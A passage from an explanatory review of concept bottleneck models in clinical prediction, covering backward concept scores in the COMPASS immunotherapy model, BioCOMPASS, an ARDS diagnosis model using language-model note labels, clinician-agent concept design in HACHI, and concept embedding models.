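The B cell score in this patient's map was evidently high, but Shen and colleagues interpret it as a *lack* of B cells because the score correlates negatively with the activity of B cell genes, including the standard markers CD19 and MS4A1. The scores for plasma cells, NK cells and innate lymphoid cells also correlate negatively with the activity of their own genes. The cytotoxic T cell and interferon-γ scores correlate positively with theirs, as expected.

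Shen and colleagues say the negative correlations reflect missing or impaired cells. That explains how to read a high score, but not why the model's B cell score falls as B cells increase. The explanation below follows from their published formulas, but is not their own.

Pre-training compares patients using the cosine of the angle between their lists of scores, u and v:

cos(u, v) = Σₖ uₖvₖ / (√(Σₖ uₖ²) × √(Σₖ vₖ²))

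Reversing the sign of the B cell score for every patient leaves the cosines unchanged, because the minus signs cancel in each product uₖvₖ and in each square. For example, if two patients have T cell and B cell scores of (2, 1) and (1, 3), the cosine is (2 + 3)/(√5 × √10) = 0.71. With the B cell scores reversed, the lists are (2, −1) and (1, −3), the products still add up to 5, and the cosine is still 0.71. The triplet loss depends only on these cosines, so it is the same whether the B cell score rises or falls with B cells.

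Training on treatment response doesn't determine the direction of a concept score either. If the score is reversed, the head can reverse its weight and make the same prediction, since −0.5 × 1.5 = 0.5 × (−1.5). The version without fine-tuning also compares patients by cosine similarity, which stays the same when a score is reversed for every patient, so it doesn't determine the direction.

The network must be able to reverse one score without reversing the rest, but all the gene sets seem to share a single scoring layer, and reversing that layer would reverse all 43 biological scores together. The methods section describes the layer as shared, and the size of the model supports this. The layers that compute concept scores from the gene vectors have 2,144 − 182 = 1,962 adjustable numbers, whereas separate scoring layers for 132 gene sets would need 132 × 33 = 4,356.

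A single score can still run backwards because each gene has its own lists of numbers, W and P. If we ignore the transformer, the score for a gene with activity x is

s = x(w·W) + (w·P + b)

where w and b belong to the shared layer. The score rises with the gene's activity if w·W is positive and falls if it is negative. The starting values of W are random and symmetrical around zero, so each gene is equally likely to start in either direction. The transformer makes the full calculation more complicated, and reversing one gene may affect others, so this shows that the training objective permits backward scores but not exactly how these ones arose.

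A simple test would be to compare the directions of the concept scores across training runs. Shen and colleagues pre-trained the model three times with different random seeds and kept the best version. If the B cell score is reversed in some of these versions but not others, its direction depends on the random seed.

If a score falls as the activity of every gene in its set rises, multiplying the score by −1 and reversing the sign of the head's weight makes the name fit without changing the predictions. A score that rises with some of its genes and falls with others is harder to fix. For example, the CD4 T cell score rises when several immune receptor genes become less active, but also when two genes related to IL-17, an inflammatory signal, become more active. Shen and colleagues interpret this as a sign of Th17 cells, a type of CD4 T cell that can suppress or support the attack on a tumour.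 Training could also have happened to reverse some genes and not others.

The uncertainty extends to exhausted T cells, one of the most important concepts in the SHAP ranking. High scores go with predicted non-response, which seems reasonable if they mean that the T cells are worn out. But Shen and colleagues place this score in their "immune deficiency" group, which they defined partly from correlations with genes. If this score is also reversed, a high value means that the tumour has few exhausted T cells, perhaps because it has few T cells of any kind, which would be a very different explanation for the same prediction.

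#### What happens when someone corrects a score

Correcting a backward score can make the prediction worse. Suppose a doctor sees the high B cell score in the table above and asks a pathologist to count the cells. The pathologist finds very few, so the doctor lowers the score from +1.5 to −1.0. Its contribution changes from −0.75 to +0.50, and the predicted chance of response rises from 22% to about 50%. But Shen and colleagues cite research linking B cells to *better* outcomes on these drugs, so a low count should not have raised the prediction. The original score was right, and the doctor changed it only because its name was misleading.

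The scores also have no natural unit. The triplet loss can reach zero only if the cosine between different patients' scores is zero or negative, which is impossible when all scores are positive. Training therefore pushes some scores below zero, and a negative score can't be a cell count. To replace a score with a pathologist's count, researchers would first have to work out how counts correspond to scores. The preprint describes no experiment in which anyone corrected a score.

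Other software already uses the scores as evidence. In *Medea*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on COMPASS, describe an AI agent that combines COMPASS's output with clinical data and published research to predict response and write a rationale. They tested it on the 298 patients in the bladder cancer trial and, in one version of the task, told it to interpret the five immune concepts that COMPASS ranked highest for each patient.

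For one man with a non-inflamed tumour, the agent correctly predicted a response, citing a moderately high cytotoxic T cell signal and interferon activity. Higher values of those scores indicate more of what their names describe. The B cell score runs in the opposite direction, so an agent that relied on the name would read a high score as a sign of many B cells, look up what B cells do, and base its explanation on that error. Accuracy might not reveal the mistake, because Sui and colleagues found that the agent was about as accurate with detailed instructions on interpreting the concepts as with none.

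### How other information can enter a score

Each gene set is a fixed list, but the transformer combines information across genes before COMPASS computes any score. Suppose, as a simplification, that the updated signal from a B cell gene is 70% its own, 20% from a gene involved in cell division, and 10% from the cancer-type code. Two patients have the same B cell activity (0.4) and the same cancer type (0.5), but different levels of cell division (0.2 and 1.2). With invented numbers:

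- Patient 1: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.37
- Patient 2: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.57

Their B cell scores differ although their B cells do not. SHAP would credit the resulting difference in the prediction to B cells.

Pre-training encourages this, because a B cell score distinguishes patients better if it also contains information about cell division. But adding the cancer type to a score doesn't help distinguish them, because pre-training always compares patients with the same cancer.

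When COMPASS is fine-tuned on several cancers, knowing the cancer type helps it predict response, because response rates differ between cancers. In Shen and colleagues' data, 39% of melanoma patients responded but only 22% of patients with bladder and urinary tract cancer did. They found that the separate cancer-type score became more important when they trained on several cohorts. If the cancer type also affects the other 43 scores, the cancer-type score's SHAP value understates how much the cancer type influences the prediction.

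Shen and colleagues regard this sensitivity to context as an advantage. A gene's activity can mean different things in different tissues, so other genes might help the model estimate B cells more accurately. They also report that simpler methods, which combine the activity of a fixed list of genes, produce spurious associations between exhausted and cytotoxic T cells, and that COMPASS reduces these. But the two cell states may often occur in the same tumour, so some association could be real. Without measurements of the cells, nobody can tell whether a weaker correlation is more accurate.

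Shen and colleagues also plotted the lists of 32 numbers from which the model computes its scores. Each concept's lists formed a separate cluster, and the clusters looked the same in the pre-training patients and in those treated with checkpoint inhibitors. They take this as evidence that the concepts are robust. But each gene's list P is the same for every patient, so a given set of genes always has the same starting point. Sets of randomly chosen genes would probably form stable clusters too.

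### Experiments that could test the scores

Concepts-task leakage (CTL) would measure whether the B cell score is more informative about response than the patients' true B cell levels, but it can't be calculated here because nobody has recorded those levels. Three other experiments would help.

The easiest test is to change the marker genes and run the model again, which requires no new patients or training. If a researcher raises the CD19 and MS4A1 values in a patient's data, the B cell score should rise and unrelated scores should hardly change. The researcher can then keep every B cell gene fixed while changing the cell division genes or switching the cancer-type code from bladder to kidney. Any change in the B cell score must then come from outside its gene set. A small change could be a legitimate adjustment for context, but a large one would be hard to defend. The test's main weakness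 is that altering a few genes can produce a combination that never occurs in real tumours.

One could also replace the 132 gene sets with random sets of the same sizes and retrain the model. If the random version predicts response equally well, the model's accuracy does not depend on the biological gene sets. This could happen, since Mahinpei and colleagues reached 92% accuracy on handwritten digits with 100 meaningless concepts. If the biological version does better, its gene sets are useful, but individual scores could still be wrong or reversed.

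Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) ran a similar control in *Interpretable Neuropsychiatric Diagnosis via Concept-Guided Graph Neural Networks*. Their model, ConceptNeuro, diagnoses psychiatric disorders in young people from brain scans, using concepts proposed by a language model, such as "reduced connectivity between amygdala and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex". They report that accuracy fell close to chance when they replaced these concepts with random ones. This suggests that the choice of concepts mattered, but the size of the fall is surprising. In ConceptNeuro's formulas, the classifier also receives the embedding of the whole scan directly, so the model fails the route test. With useless concepts, it should still have been able to use that embedding and do about as well as an ordinary network, which was 61–63% accurate for anxiety.

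The most informative experiment would be to stain tumour samples for B cells, plasma cells and NK cells, count them, and compare each count with the score for the same patient. This would reveal any backward scores and provide the missing concept labels. With those labels, researchers could calculate CTL and test whether a score still predicts response among patients with similar cell counts. For cytotoxic T cells, they could start with the CD8 stains from the bladder cancer trial.

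The preprint's methods section describes none of these experiments. Consultant360's summary of the journal version doesn't mention them either, but a short summary could easily omit such controls. The summary lists "mechanistic hypothesis generation" among the model's possible uses. This claim is more modest than Zitnik Lab's statement that COMPASS highlights the biology driving response, and it fits the evidence better.

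### BioCOMPASS: training with outside biomarkers

Hashim and colleagues object that COMPASS has no way to check its concepts against outside biomarkers during training. Their modified version, BioCOMPASS, adds four components:

- *Pathway consistency.* A small extra network predicts 42 measures of immune pathway activity from the average of the gene vectors. Training penalises its errors, which encourages the transformer to keep information about these pathways.
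- *Concept alignment.* Training penalises the difference between outside biomarkers, such as estimates of cell types, and a weighted combination of the 44 concept scores.
- *Auxiliary tasks.* Further small networks use the concept scores to predict TIDE, another biomarker called IPRES, and the tumour's immune type.
- *Treatment gating.* The model multiplies each concept score by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on whether the drug targets PD-1, CTLA-4 or both. For example, it could give T cell scores more influence for one type of drug than for another.

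The biomarkers are needed only during training. For a new patient, the model needs gene activity and the type of treatment.

Hashim and colleagues compared BioCOMPASS with COMPASS in the eight-cohort test described in the previous section, which used 900 samples from bladder, kidney, skin and stomach cancers. Both models started from the same pre-trained version, and the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals across those repeats, so they don't include the uncertainty from having only eight cohorts.

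| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| COMPASS | 63.1% ± 5.4 | 71.0% ± 2.9 |
| BioCOMPASS | 70.0% ± 1.8 | 73.6% ± 1.3 |
| Without treatment gating | 72.1% ± 3.3 | 64.2% ± 4.5 |
| Without pathway consistency | 72.2% ± 2.9 | 67.5% ± 3.5 |
| Without concept alignment | 72.5% ± 3.0 | 68.1% ± 3.5 |
| Without auxiliary tasks | 72.6% ± 3.1 | 68.3% ± 3.1 |

BioCOMPASS was more accurate than COMPASS, and its results varied less between runs. The gain in AUROC was smaller, and the two models' intervals overlap. BioCOMPASS also had higher average accuracy and AUROC when the researchers left out a whole cancer type or treatment target.

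The last four rows come from an ablation study, in which Hashim and colleagues removed one component at a time. Removing treatment gating reduced AUROC the most, so they conclude that gating contributed the most. Oddly, every reduced version had higher accuracy but lower AUROC than the full model. The first two rows average four runs and the others average five, and the full model's results for the same five runs aren't given, so the two parts of the table may not be comparable. Among the reduced versions, the one without gating did have the lowest AUROC, but its interval overlaps with the others.

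#### Does better prediction mean better concepts?

Treatment gating adds the type of drug to the model's inputs, which can improve predictions without making any score a better measure of its concept. It can't correct a backward score, because multiplying the score by a number between 0 and 1 never changes its sign.

Concept alignment sounds like the solution, but its formula is too permissive:

L = ‖CW − B‖²

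Here C holds the patients' concept scores, B holds their biomarkers, and W is a table of weights that the model learns. If the B cell score is the exact negative of the B cell biomarker, a weight of −1 in W still produces a perfect match. If the model has stored its information about B cells in the score labeled "liver cells", the weights in W can draw on that score instead. The penalty only requires that the 44 scores together contain the biomarker information. The auxiliary tasks have the same limitation, because their networks can also combine the scores in any way.

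A stricter penalty would pair each concept with its own biomarker. For B cells, it could be (c − b)², where c is the B cell score and b is the biomarker, both standardised. The loss would then be large if the score fell as the biomarker rose, or if the B cell information were stored under another concept's name.

Hashim and colleagues report how well BioCOMPASS predicts response, but not how well its individual scores match the biomarkers. The improved predictions are not evidence that the scores represent their concepts better, because leakage can also improve predictions, as it did in the knee models with a single concept. A useful follow-up would measure the size and sign of the correlation between each score and its biomarker in held-out patients.

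### Fixing the direction of a concept's effect

Wang and colleagues took a different approach in ConceptNeuro by adding prior knowledge about direction. They label a concept +1 if they expect stronger connectivity and −1 if they expect weaker connectivity, and penalise weights with the wrong sign:

penalty = λ Σ max(0, −δW)²

Here δ is the direction label, and W is the weight from the concept to a diagnosis. If δ = +1, a weight of 0.5 has no penalty, while a weight of −0.5 adds a penalty of 0.25λ. The sum covers every concept and possible diagnosis.

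Penalizing negative weights does not ensure that a higher concept score makes the disorder more likely. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the model has one weight for "disorder" and another for "no disorder", and the prediction depends on the difference between them. If these weights are 0.2 and 0.7, both are positive and there is no penalty, but a higher score makes the disorder *less* likely. The penalty would have to apply to the difference to fix the direction of the score's effect. The same is true of COMPASS, whose head computes separate sums for response and non-response.

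Even a corrected penalty on the head would not guarantee that a score measures the concept it is named after. Suppose the developers of COMPASS required B cells to have a positive effect on response. If they trained only the head, a backward B cell score would probably end up with a weight of zero, and the model would lose its information about B cells. If they also trained the encoder, the score's direction might be corrected, but the score could also come to reflect anything else that favours response. In ConceptNeuro, too, a positive weight on a score need not mean that stronger connectivity has a positive effect, because the score measures the similarity between an embedding of the whole brain and an embedding of the regions in the concept.

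Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their expected directions may be wrong, or may not apply to every patient with a disorder that varies from person to person. Their ablation study doesn't test the direction penalty on its own, so the penalty's effect on accuracy is unknown.

For COMPASS, the constraint is safer between the genes and the score, because developers can be confident that more CD19 activity should usually mean a higher B cell score, whether or not B cells help the patient. They could penalise any score that correlates negatively with the average activity of its own marker genes, and let the head learn from the data whether B cells help.

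## Diagnosing acute lung injury in intensive care: what happens when concepts are missing

COMPASS has many gene measurements but no measured values for its concepts. Intensive-care databases record many concepts, but some of the facts doctors rely on most appear only in written notes. In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) trained a model without those facts and then used a language model to supply them.

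### How doctors recognise ARDS

Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is a sudden, widespread inflammation of the lungs. *A New Global Definition of Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* (Matthay, Arabi and colleagues, 2024) lists triggers such as pneumonia, trauma, transfusion and aspiration (breathing in food or stomach contents). Blood vessels in the lungs leak, fluid fills the air sacs, and too little oxygen reaches the blood. "Acute lung injury" is an older term for milder cases, according to *Organ Crosstalk During Injury*.

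The diagnosis has four main criteria:

- *Timing.* Breathing failure starts or worsens within a week of the trigger or of new symptoms.
- *Oxygen.* The pressure of oxygen in arterial blood, divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, is at most 300 mmHg. A healthy person breathing ordinary air has a ratio of about 450.
- *Imaging.* Scans show cloudy areas in both lungs.
- *Cause.* Heart failure or excess fluid is not the main explanation.

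The last criterion matters because a failing heart also pushes fluid into the lungs. Doctors can use an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, to tell heart failure from acute lung injury.

### The patients and the first 14 concepts

Narain and colleagues selected 1,953 adults from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. All had an oxygen ratio below 300 for three days in a row on breathing support, or for two days if they died on the third. A clinician then read their notes, X-ray reports and echocardiograms and diagnosed ARDS in 1,030 of them (52.7%). Agreement on these diagnoses was 86% in a sample of 100 patients.

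Every patient already met the oxygen criterion, so the diagnosis depended mostly on the imaging and the cause. The first concept set covered neither properly because it used only the numbers and codes in the database, while findings from X-rays and heart scans are in free-text reports.

The model received 21 inputs, including blood pressure, urine output and time on a ventilator. Twelve of its 14 concepts were scores from the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which grades how badly an organ is failing. The model predicted the worst score of the stay, the worst in the first 24 hours, and the average for each of the lungs, heart and circulation, kidneys, and nervous system. The other two concepts were moderate respiratory comorbidity (one or two existing lung conditions) and severe comorbidity (three or more).

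The input "other respiratory diseases" may have revealed the diagnosis, because it covers diagnosis codes J80 to J99, and J80 is the code for ARDS. If the codes came from the same hospital stay, some patients' ARDS was counted as an existing condition. Hospitals often fail to code ARDS, which limits the problem.

### What the model can hide

A concept set is complete, in Espinosa Zarlenga's definition, if the input adds almost nothing about the outcome once the concepts are known:

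I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, name an insufficient concept set as one of two causes of corrupted concept scores.

This can happen with the comorbidity concepts. Suppose one patient's only lung condition is pneumonia and another's is chronic bronchitis. Both have the concept label "moderate", but only pneumonia is a common trigger for ARDS. The encoder can distinguish these patients because it receives a separate input for each type of condition, while the head receives only the concept scores. Joint training therefore rewards the encoder for giving the patients different scores, such as 0.95 for the first and 0.75 for the second, because the difference gives the head information about pneumonia that the shared label leaves out.

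However, the encoder can leak only information that it receives. It has no echocardiogram, so it can at best roughly predict heart failure from blood pressure and drug doses. Leaving out a concept is likely to cause leakage if the input still contains information about it, but otherwise the model makes more mistakes.

The developers could also have avoided leakage in this case by giving the head the recorded SOFA scores instead of training an encoder to predict them. These scores follow published rules and were already in the database.

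### Eight concepts from the notes

Narain and colleagues used the language model Llama 3 to answer eight yes-or-no questions about each patient's notes. For seven of them, it searched for signs of a specific condition. It searched discharge summaries for pneumonia, aspiration, pancreatitis, cardiac arrest and transfusion-related lung injury, and X-ray reports for cloudy areas in both lungs. For heart failure, it used the echocardiogram reports first and then the discharge summary. The eighth question was whether the discharge summary gave an overall impression of ARDS.

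The prediction head received the answers directly as 0 or 1, alongside the 14 predicted scores. The model relies on discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay, so it can label old records for research but cannot diagnose a patient on arrival.

The researchers checked three of the eight concepts against expert labels.

| Concept | Patients who had it | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
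|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 39.8% | 56% | 97% | 69% | 60% |
| Heart failure | 34.4% | 53% | 92% | 69% | 66% |
| Pancreatitis | 2.7% | 24% | 96% | 92% | 97% |

The language model missed few cases (high recall) but raised many false alarms (low precision). These figures imply that it reported pneumonia in about half of the patients without pneumonia, and heart failure in 43% of the patients without heart failure.

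One likely reason is how the researchers combined the model's outputs. They split long notes into chunks and recorded "yes" if its output was "yes" for any chunk. With five chunks and a 13% chance of a mistaken "yes" in each, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50%. They also kept the instructions simple, to measure the value of the concepts without the effect of careful prompting.

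The eighth concept has a more basic problem, because it is the outcome. Narain and colleagues argue that the notes are independent of the labelling process, but the clinician who assigned the diagnoses read the same kinds of notes. If a discharge summary records that the patient had ARDS, both the clinician and the language model are likely to repeat it.

### Accuracy with and without the notes

| Model | Accuracy, 21 inputs only | Accuracy with the eight note concepts |
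|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 69% | 79% |
| Neural network without a concept layer | 69% | 79% |
| Logistic regression | 66% | 78% |
| Random forest | 70% | 79% |
| XGBoost | 71% | 79% |

The bottleneck barely reduced accuracy. The notes improved every model by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the gain came from new information about the patients, not from anything particular to concept models. Eight yes-or-no answers were about as useful as the full text of the notes. A black-box model that combined the 21 inputs with embeddings of the notes from the language model ClinicalBERT was 78% accurate.

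When the researchers added one note concept at a time, pneumonia helped most (76% accuracy), followed by the impression of ARDS (73%). So the improvement did not depend entirely on the impression of ARDS, which restates the outcome. The researchers say that removing any single concept made the model worse, but they don't report its accuracy when the impression of ARDS is removed and the other seven concepts are kept.

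The extended model missed far fewer ARDS cases than the plain model (22 versus 77), but it was no better at ruling ARDS out, with 55 false alarms versus 46. Results were similar in a separate group of 50 patients, 21 of whom had ARDS. The extended model found 20 of these cases and raised nine false alarms, while the plain model found 12 and raised seven. Adding a heart failure concept should have reduced false alarms, but its label was wrong for nearly half of the patients it flagged, which made it a poor basis for excluding ARDS.

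### Leakage before and after

Concepts-task leakage (CTL) measures how much extra information a concept score carries about the outcome, and interconcept leakage (ICL) measures how much extra information it carries about other concepts. Both range from 0 to 1.

| Concept | CTL, plain → extended | ICL, plain → extended |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs, worst in 24 hours | 0.029 → 0.029 | 0.007 → 0.020 |
| Lungs, worst of stay | 0 → 0.036 | 0.011 → 0.004 |
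| Lungs, average | 0 → 0 | 0.008 → 0.020 |
| Circulation, worst in 24 hours | 0 → 0.009 | 0.023 → 0.014 |
| Circulation, worst of stay | 0 → 0.009 | 0.010 → 0.008 |
| Circulation, average | 0 → 0.043 | 0.021 → 0.018 |
| Kidneys, worst in 24 hours | 0.024 → 0.001 | 0.017 → 0.015 |
| Kidneys, worst of stay | 0 → 0.069 | 0.022 → 0.009 |
| Kidneys, average | 0.077 → 0.051 | 0.011 → 0.009 |
| Nervous system, worst in 24 hours | 0 → 0.010 | 0.032 → 0.008 |
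| Nervous system, worst of stay | 0.021 → 0 | 0.024 → 0.008 |
| Nervous system, average | 0.006 → 0.011 | 0.027 → 0.005 |
| Moderate comorbidity | 0.010 → 0.015 | 0 → 0 |
| Severe comorbidity | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The table gives no margins of error, so it does not show a clear change in leakage in either direction. Narain and colleagues conclude that the extended model leaks less, because ICL fell and CTL did not materially change. Average ICL did fall, from 0.015 to 0.010, but it rose for two of the three lung scores, which are the concepts closest to the diagnosis. Average CTL rose from 0.012 to 0.020, with increases for eight of the 14 concepts, the largest for the worst kidney score.

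All the values are small. The largest is 0.077, which means that the score's surplus information amounts to about 8% of the uncertainty about the diagnosis. Small values make sense if most of the missing information was never in the 21 inputs.

The table also omits the eight note concepts, where leakage is a more serious concern. Most of them have no true values to compare with the language model's answers, but the expert labels for pneumonia would allow a test. If the model's false reports of pneumonia were more common in patients with ARDS, its answers would carry information about ARDS beyond whether the patient has pneumonia.

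The researchers also cite as evidence a rise in mutual information between the predicted and true diagnoses, from 0.08 to 0.21. Mutual information here measures how good the predictions are. Leakage can raise it too, as it did in the knee models with a single concept.

### Correcting only the patients the model got wrong

Narain and colleagues tested interventions only on misdiagnosed patients. Because the diagnosis is yes or no, any change that flips a wrong prediction makes it right, even if the new concept value is meaningless.

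In the plain model, replacing three of the scores with their true values fixed 24 of the 77 missed cases and 40 of the 46 false alarms. Replacing them with the average across training patients, which carries no information about the individual patient, fixed 26 missed cases and 40 false alarms. In the extended model, true values did help more than averages, fixing 45 of the 55 false alarms compared with 10.

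The researchers also tried adjusting the other scores in proportion to their correlation with the corrected one, which is sensible because organs often fail together. This fixed more errors (38 of the 77 missed cases in the plain model, using true values). But moving more scores also flips more predictions, so part of the gain may again come from testing only the errors.

After corrections to both kinds of concept, the extended model's accuracy reached 96–100%. A doctor could not reproduce this, because nobody knows in advance which predictions are wrong, and the same changes might make correct predictions wrong. Some corrections also give the model the answer, so a doctor who could make them would not need the prediction. In one case, the model wrongly diagnosed ARDS because the language model had found ARDS and pneumonia in the notes, and the researchers fixed the error by changing the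 ARDS concept.

### How good are machine-made labels?

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compared machine-made labels with human ones on three sets of images: artificial shapes, celebrity faces and birds. Within each set, every model used the same list of concepts, so the models differed only in where their labels came from and how they were trained.

The machine labels came from vision-language models, which process both images and text. CLIP scores how well an image matches a phrase such as "grey hair". Grounding DINO looks for the described feature and draws a box around it. LLaVA answers a question about whether the feature is present.

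The labels' quality varied widely. Grounding DINO's labels had 97% precision and 90% recall on birds, but only 56% and 54% on faces. The best labels for the artificial shapes came from CLIP and had about 30% precision and recall. The researchers suspect that these images differed too much from the ones the labelling models were trained on.

The next table shows results for bottleneck models trained on the labels to predict a celebrity's gender or a bird's species. F1 combines precision and recall. The leakage measure compares how well the concept scores predict the outcome with how well the true concepts predict it.

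| Images | Source of concept labels | Outcome (F1) | Concept accuracy (AUROC) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | People | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Faces | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Faces | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Faces | LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Birds | People | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Birds | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Birds | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
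| Birds | LLaVA | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 |

(The CLIP rows show one of two CLIP-based models in the study. An AUROC far below 0.5 would normally mean that scores run backwards, so these figures are safer for comparing models than as exact values.)

On face images, the models with machine-made labels predicted the outcome at least as well as the one with human labels, even though their concept scores were much worse and they leaked more. Checking only the predictions would not have revealed either problem.

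The low leakage on birds is limited evidence that the models relied only on the concepts. All birds of a species share the same labels, so the true concepts already identify most species and the scores can add little. The CLIP-based model identified birds almost as well as the model with human labels even though its concept scores were poor, so it was probably using information that the leakage measure did not detect.

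Labelling errors persisted in 2026, although newer models should make fewer mistakes than these labelling models and Llama 3, which are now old. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), a multimodal model's labels for bird photographs agreed with human labels 74% of the time when it saw one image at a time, and 69% when it saw a grid of images. Some of the disagreement reflects errors in the human labels. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) tested a language model's labels for biomedical concepts in text, which is closer to the ARDS task. They matched manual labels poorly, especially for a new and finely divided vocabulary, and the study concludes that the model's labels cannot yet replace manual work.

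### Clinicians and an AI agent choosing concepts together

The problem with the "impression of ARDS" concept was the choice of concept, so more accurate labelling would not have fixed it. In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) had clinicians repeatedly review the choice of concepts while an AI agent did most of the searching.

In the HACHI system, a language model extracts key phrases from the notes, and a statistical model finds which phrases predict the outcome. An agent turns the predictive phrases into yes-or-no questions, which serve as the concepts, answers each question for every patient, and fits a logistic regression to the answers. It then tries replacing one concept at a time and keeps a replacement if it improves predictions. After each round, clinicians and data scientists spend one to two hours reviewing the concepts, weights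 and errors, and change the instructions or the data.

#### Brain injury in children

The first task was to identify traumatic brain injury in children who came to an emergency department after a blow to the head. The initial dataset had 400 children with this injury and 400 without it. The model could use five concepts.

The first round had an AUROC of 0.92, but the clinicians objected to two concepts. One was "brain bleed", which doctors usually diagnose from a CT scan. Many children had already been scanned at other hospitals before they arrived, so their notes contained the diagnosis. The other concept was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. This reflected how doctors wrote their notes. The team removed children with earlier scan results and allowed only questions about the patient, not the note.

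CTL would not have detected the problem with "brain bleed", because it tests for information in a score beyond its concept, and here the concept itself revealed the outcome. The same is true of the impression of ARDS. Finding this kind of error requires someone who knows how the records were produced.

In the second round, a normal coma score appeared to raise the risk, so the team told the agent to accept only concepts whose weights had the medically expected sign. After the third round, the team found that the model worked much better at one hospital campus (AUROC 0.93) than at the other (0.71), which had supplied only a quarter of the patients. Giving the campuses equal weight raised the lower AUROC to 0.80 without reducing the higher one.

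The final model used loss of consciousness, altered mental state, headache, head trauma and normal gait. Its overall AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.75 for PECARN, the most widely used rule for this decision, and 0.88 for a model based on an unrefined list of risk factors. However, the team had adjusted the model after seeing its results in each round and did not test it on children from a later period.

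#### Kidney injury after surgery

The second task does have a later test. The team used ten concepts and the anaesthetist's preoperative notes to predict which adults would develop acute kidney injury within a week of general surgery. They trained and first tested the model on 800 patients with kidney injury and 800 without.

| Round | Main change | AUROC, original period | AUROC, later period |
|---|---|---|---|
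| 1 | Patient characteristics only | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Added type of surgery and more specific risks | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 3 | Added precise definitions and considered medications | 0.73 | 0.76 |

All the improvement in the later period came in the second round, after the team noticed that the default instructions had limited the agent's first concepts to patient characteristics, leaving out the surgery. Adding concepts about the surgery probably explains much of the gain, although the team also asked for more specific concepts in that round. An established risk score for these patients reached 0.67 in the later period.

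The third round replaced vague concepts with definitions such as a heart rate above 100 beats per minute. Feng and colleagues say this precision improved predictions, but the later results do not support that. The main benefit of precise definitions may be that different clinicians would answer the questions the same way.

Feng and colleagues expect clinicians to answer the questions themselves when using the model, without a language model. A doctor would then know exactly what each score meant. But they fitted the weights to the language model's answers, and they rely on earlier research for the accuracy of such answers. If the language model reports heart failure too readily, as Llama 3 did in the ARDS study, the fitted weight will probably be too small for a doctor's more careful "yes".

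## Three 2026 systems for hospital notes, brain scans and EEG: what the bottleneck costs in accuracy

The knee bottlenecks matched a black-box model because their ten concepts nearly determined the grade, but most clinical outcomes have no such complete list of concepts. For those outcomes, developers can either accept a less accurate model or give the prediction head more information than a list of named scores. Three systems from 2026, for hospital notes, brain scans and EEG recordings, use the second approach. Widening the bottleneck in this way goes back to a 2022 design called the concept embedding model.

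### From one number to a vector

A single score per concept can carry too little information for the task. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) includes a test on celebrity photographs with six yes-or-no concepts and 256 possible classes. Six yes-or-no answers have only 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so a head that receives hard scores can predict at most 64 of the 256 classes. A linear head is also limited because it cannot represent interactions between concepts.

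A concept embedding model computes two vectors for each concept i. The first, c⁺ᵢ, represents the concept as present, and the second, c⁻ᵢ, represents it as absent. A small scoring layer turns the pair into a probability, p̂ᵢ, which is the score the user sees. The head receives a mixture of the vectors:

ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢc⁺ᵢ + (1 − p̂ᵢ)c⁻ᵢ

In one bird model with 28 concepts and 16 numbers per vector, the head received 448 numbers instead of 28. To correct a concept, the user sets p̂ᵢ to 1 or 0, which leaves only one of the two vectors. Training prepares the head for such corrections by replacing each probability with the true label a quarter of the time.

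The wider bottleneck recovered the lost accuracy, though none of the five datasets was medical. On artificial data whose concepts carried little information about the outcome, it was up to 45 percentage points more accurate than models that score each concept with a single number. On the celebrity photographs, it was about 5 points more accurate than a network without concepts. Average concept accuracy was similar across the concept models.

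In exchange, the reader can no longer work out the prediction from the scores. The invented example below uses two patients, two-number vectors, and a linear head with weights of 0.5 and −0.5.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed T cell score | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Vector for "present" | (2, 1) | (0.5, 3) |
| Vector for "absent" | (−1, 0.5) | (−1, 0) |
| Mixture the head receives | (1.4, 0.9) | (0.2, 2.4) |
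| Contribution to the prediction | +0.25 | −1.10 |
| Contribution after correcting the score to 1 | +0.50 | −1.25 |

A doctor sees the same T cell score for both patients, but it raises one patient's prediction and lowers the other's. If she confirms the T cells in both, the predictions move further apart. To find out why, she would have to interpret vectors with unlabeled entries. The displayed scores influence the prediction but do not determine it, so the model fails the route test.

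Checking the displayed scores for leakage would not help her either, because the extra information can be in the vectors. When Parisini and colleagues gave concept errors more weight, leakage in the probabilities fell, but the vectors held more information about other concepts. They also cite a bird experiment in which removing up to 90% of the concepts left accuracy essentially unchanged, which is hard to explain if the predictions depended mainly on the named concepts.

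Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues present two further results as strengths, but both also fit this criticism. The vectors for the 28 bird concepts predicted the other 84 concepts with 94% accuracy, so they held information about much more than their own concepts. Setting a few concepts to the wrong value did little harm, perhaps because the "wrong" vectors still carried information about the species. This protects against a doctor's mistake, but it also means that a concept's value matters less than it appears to on the display.

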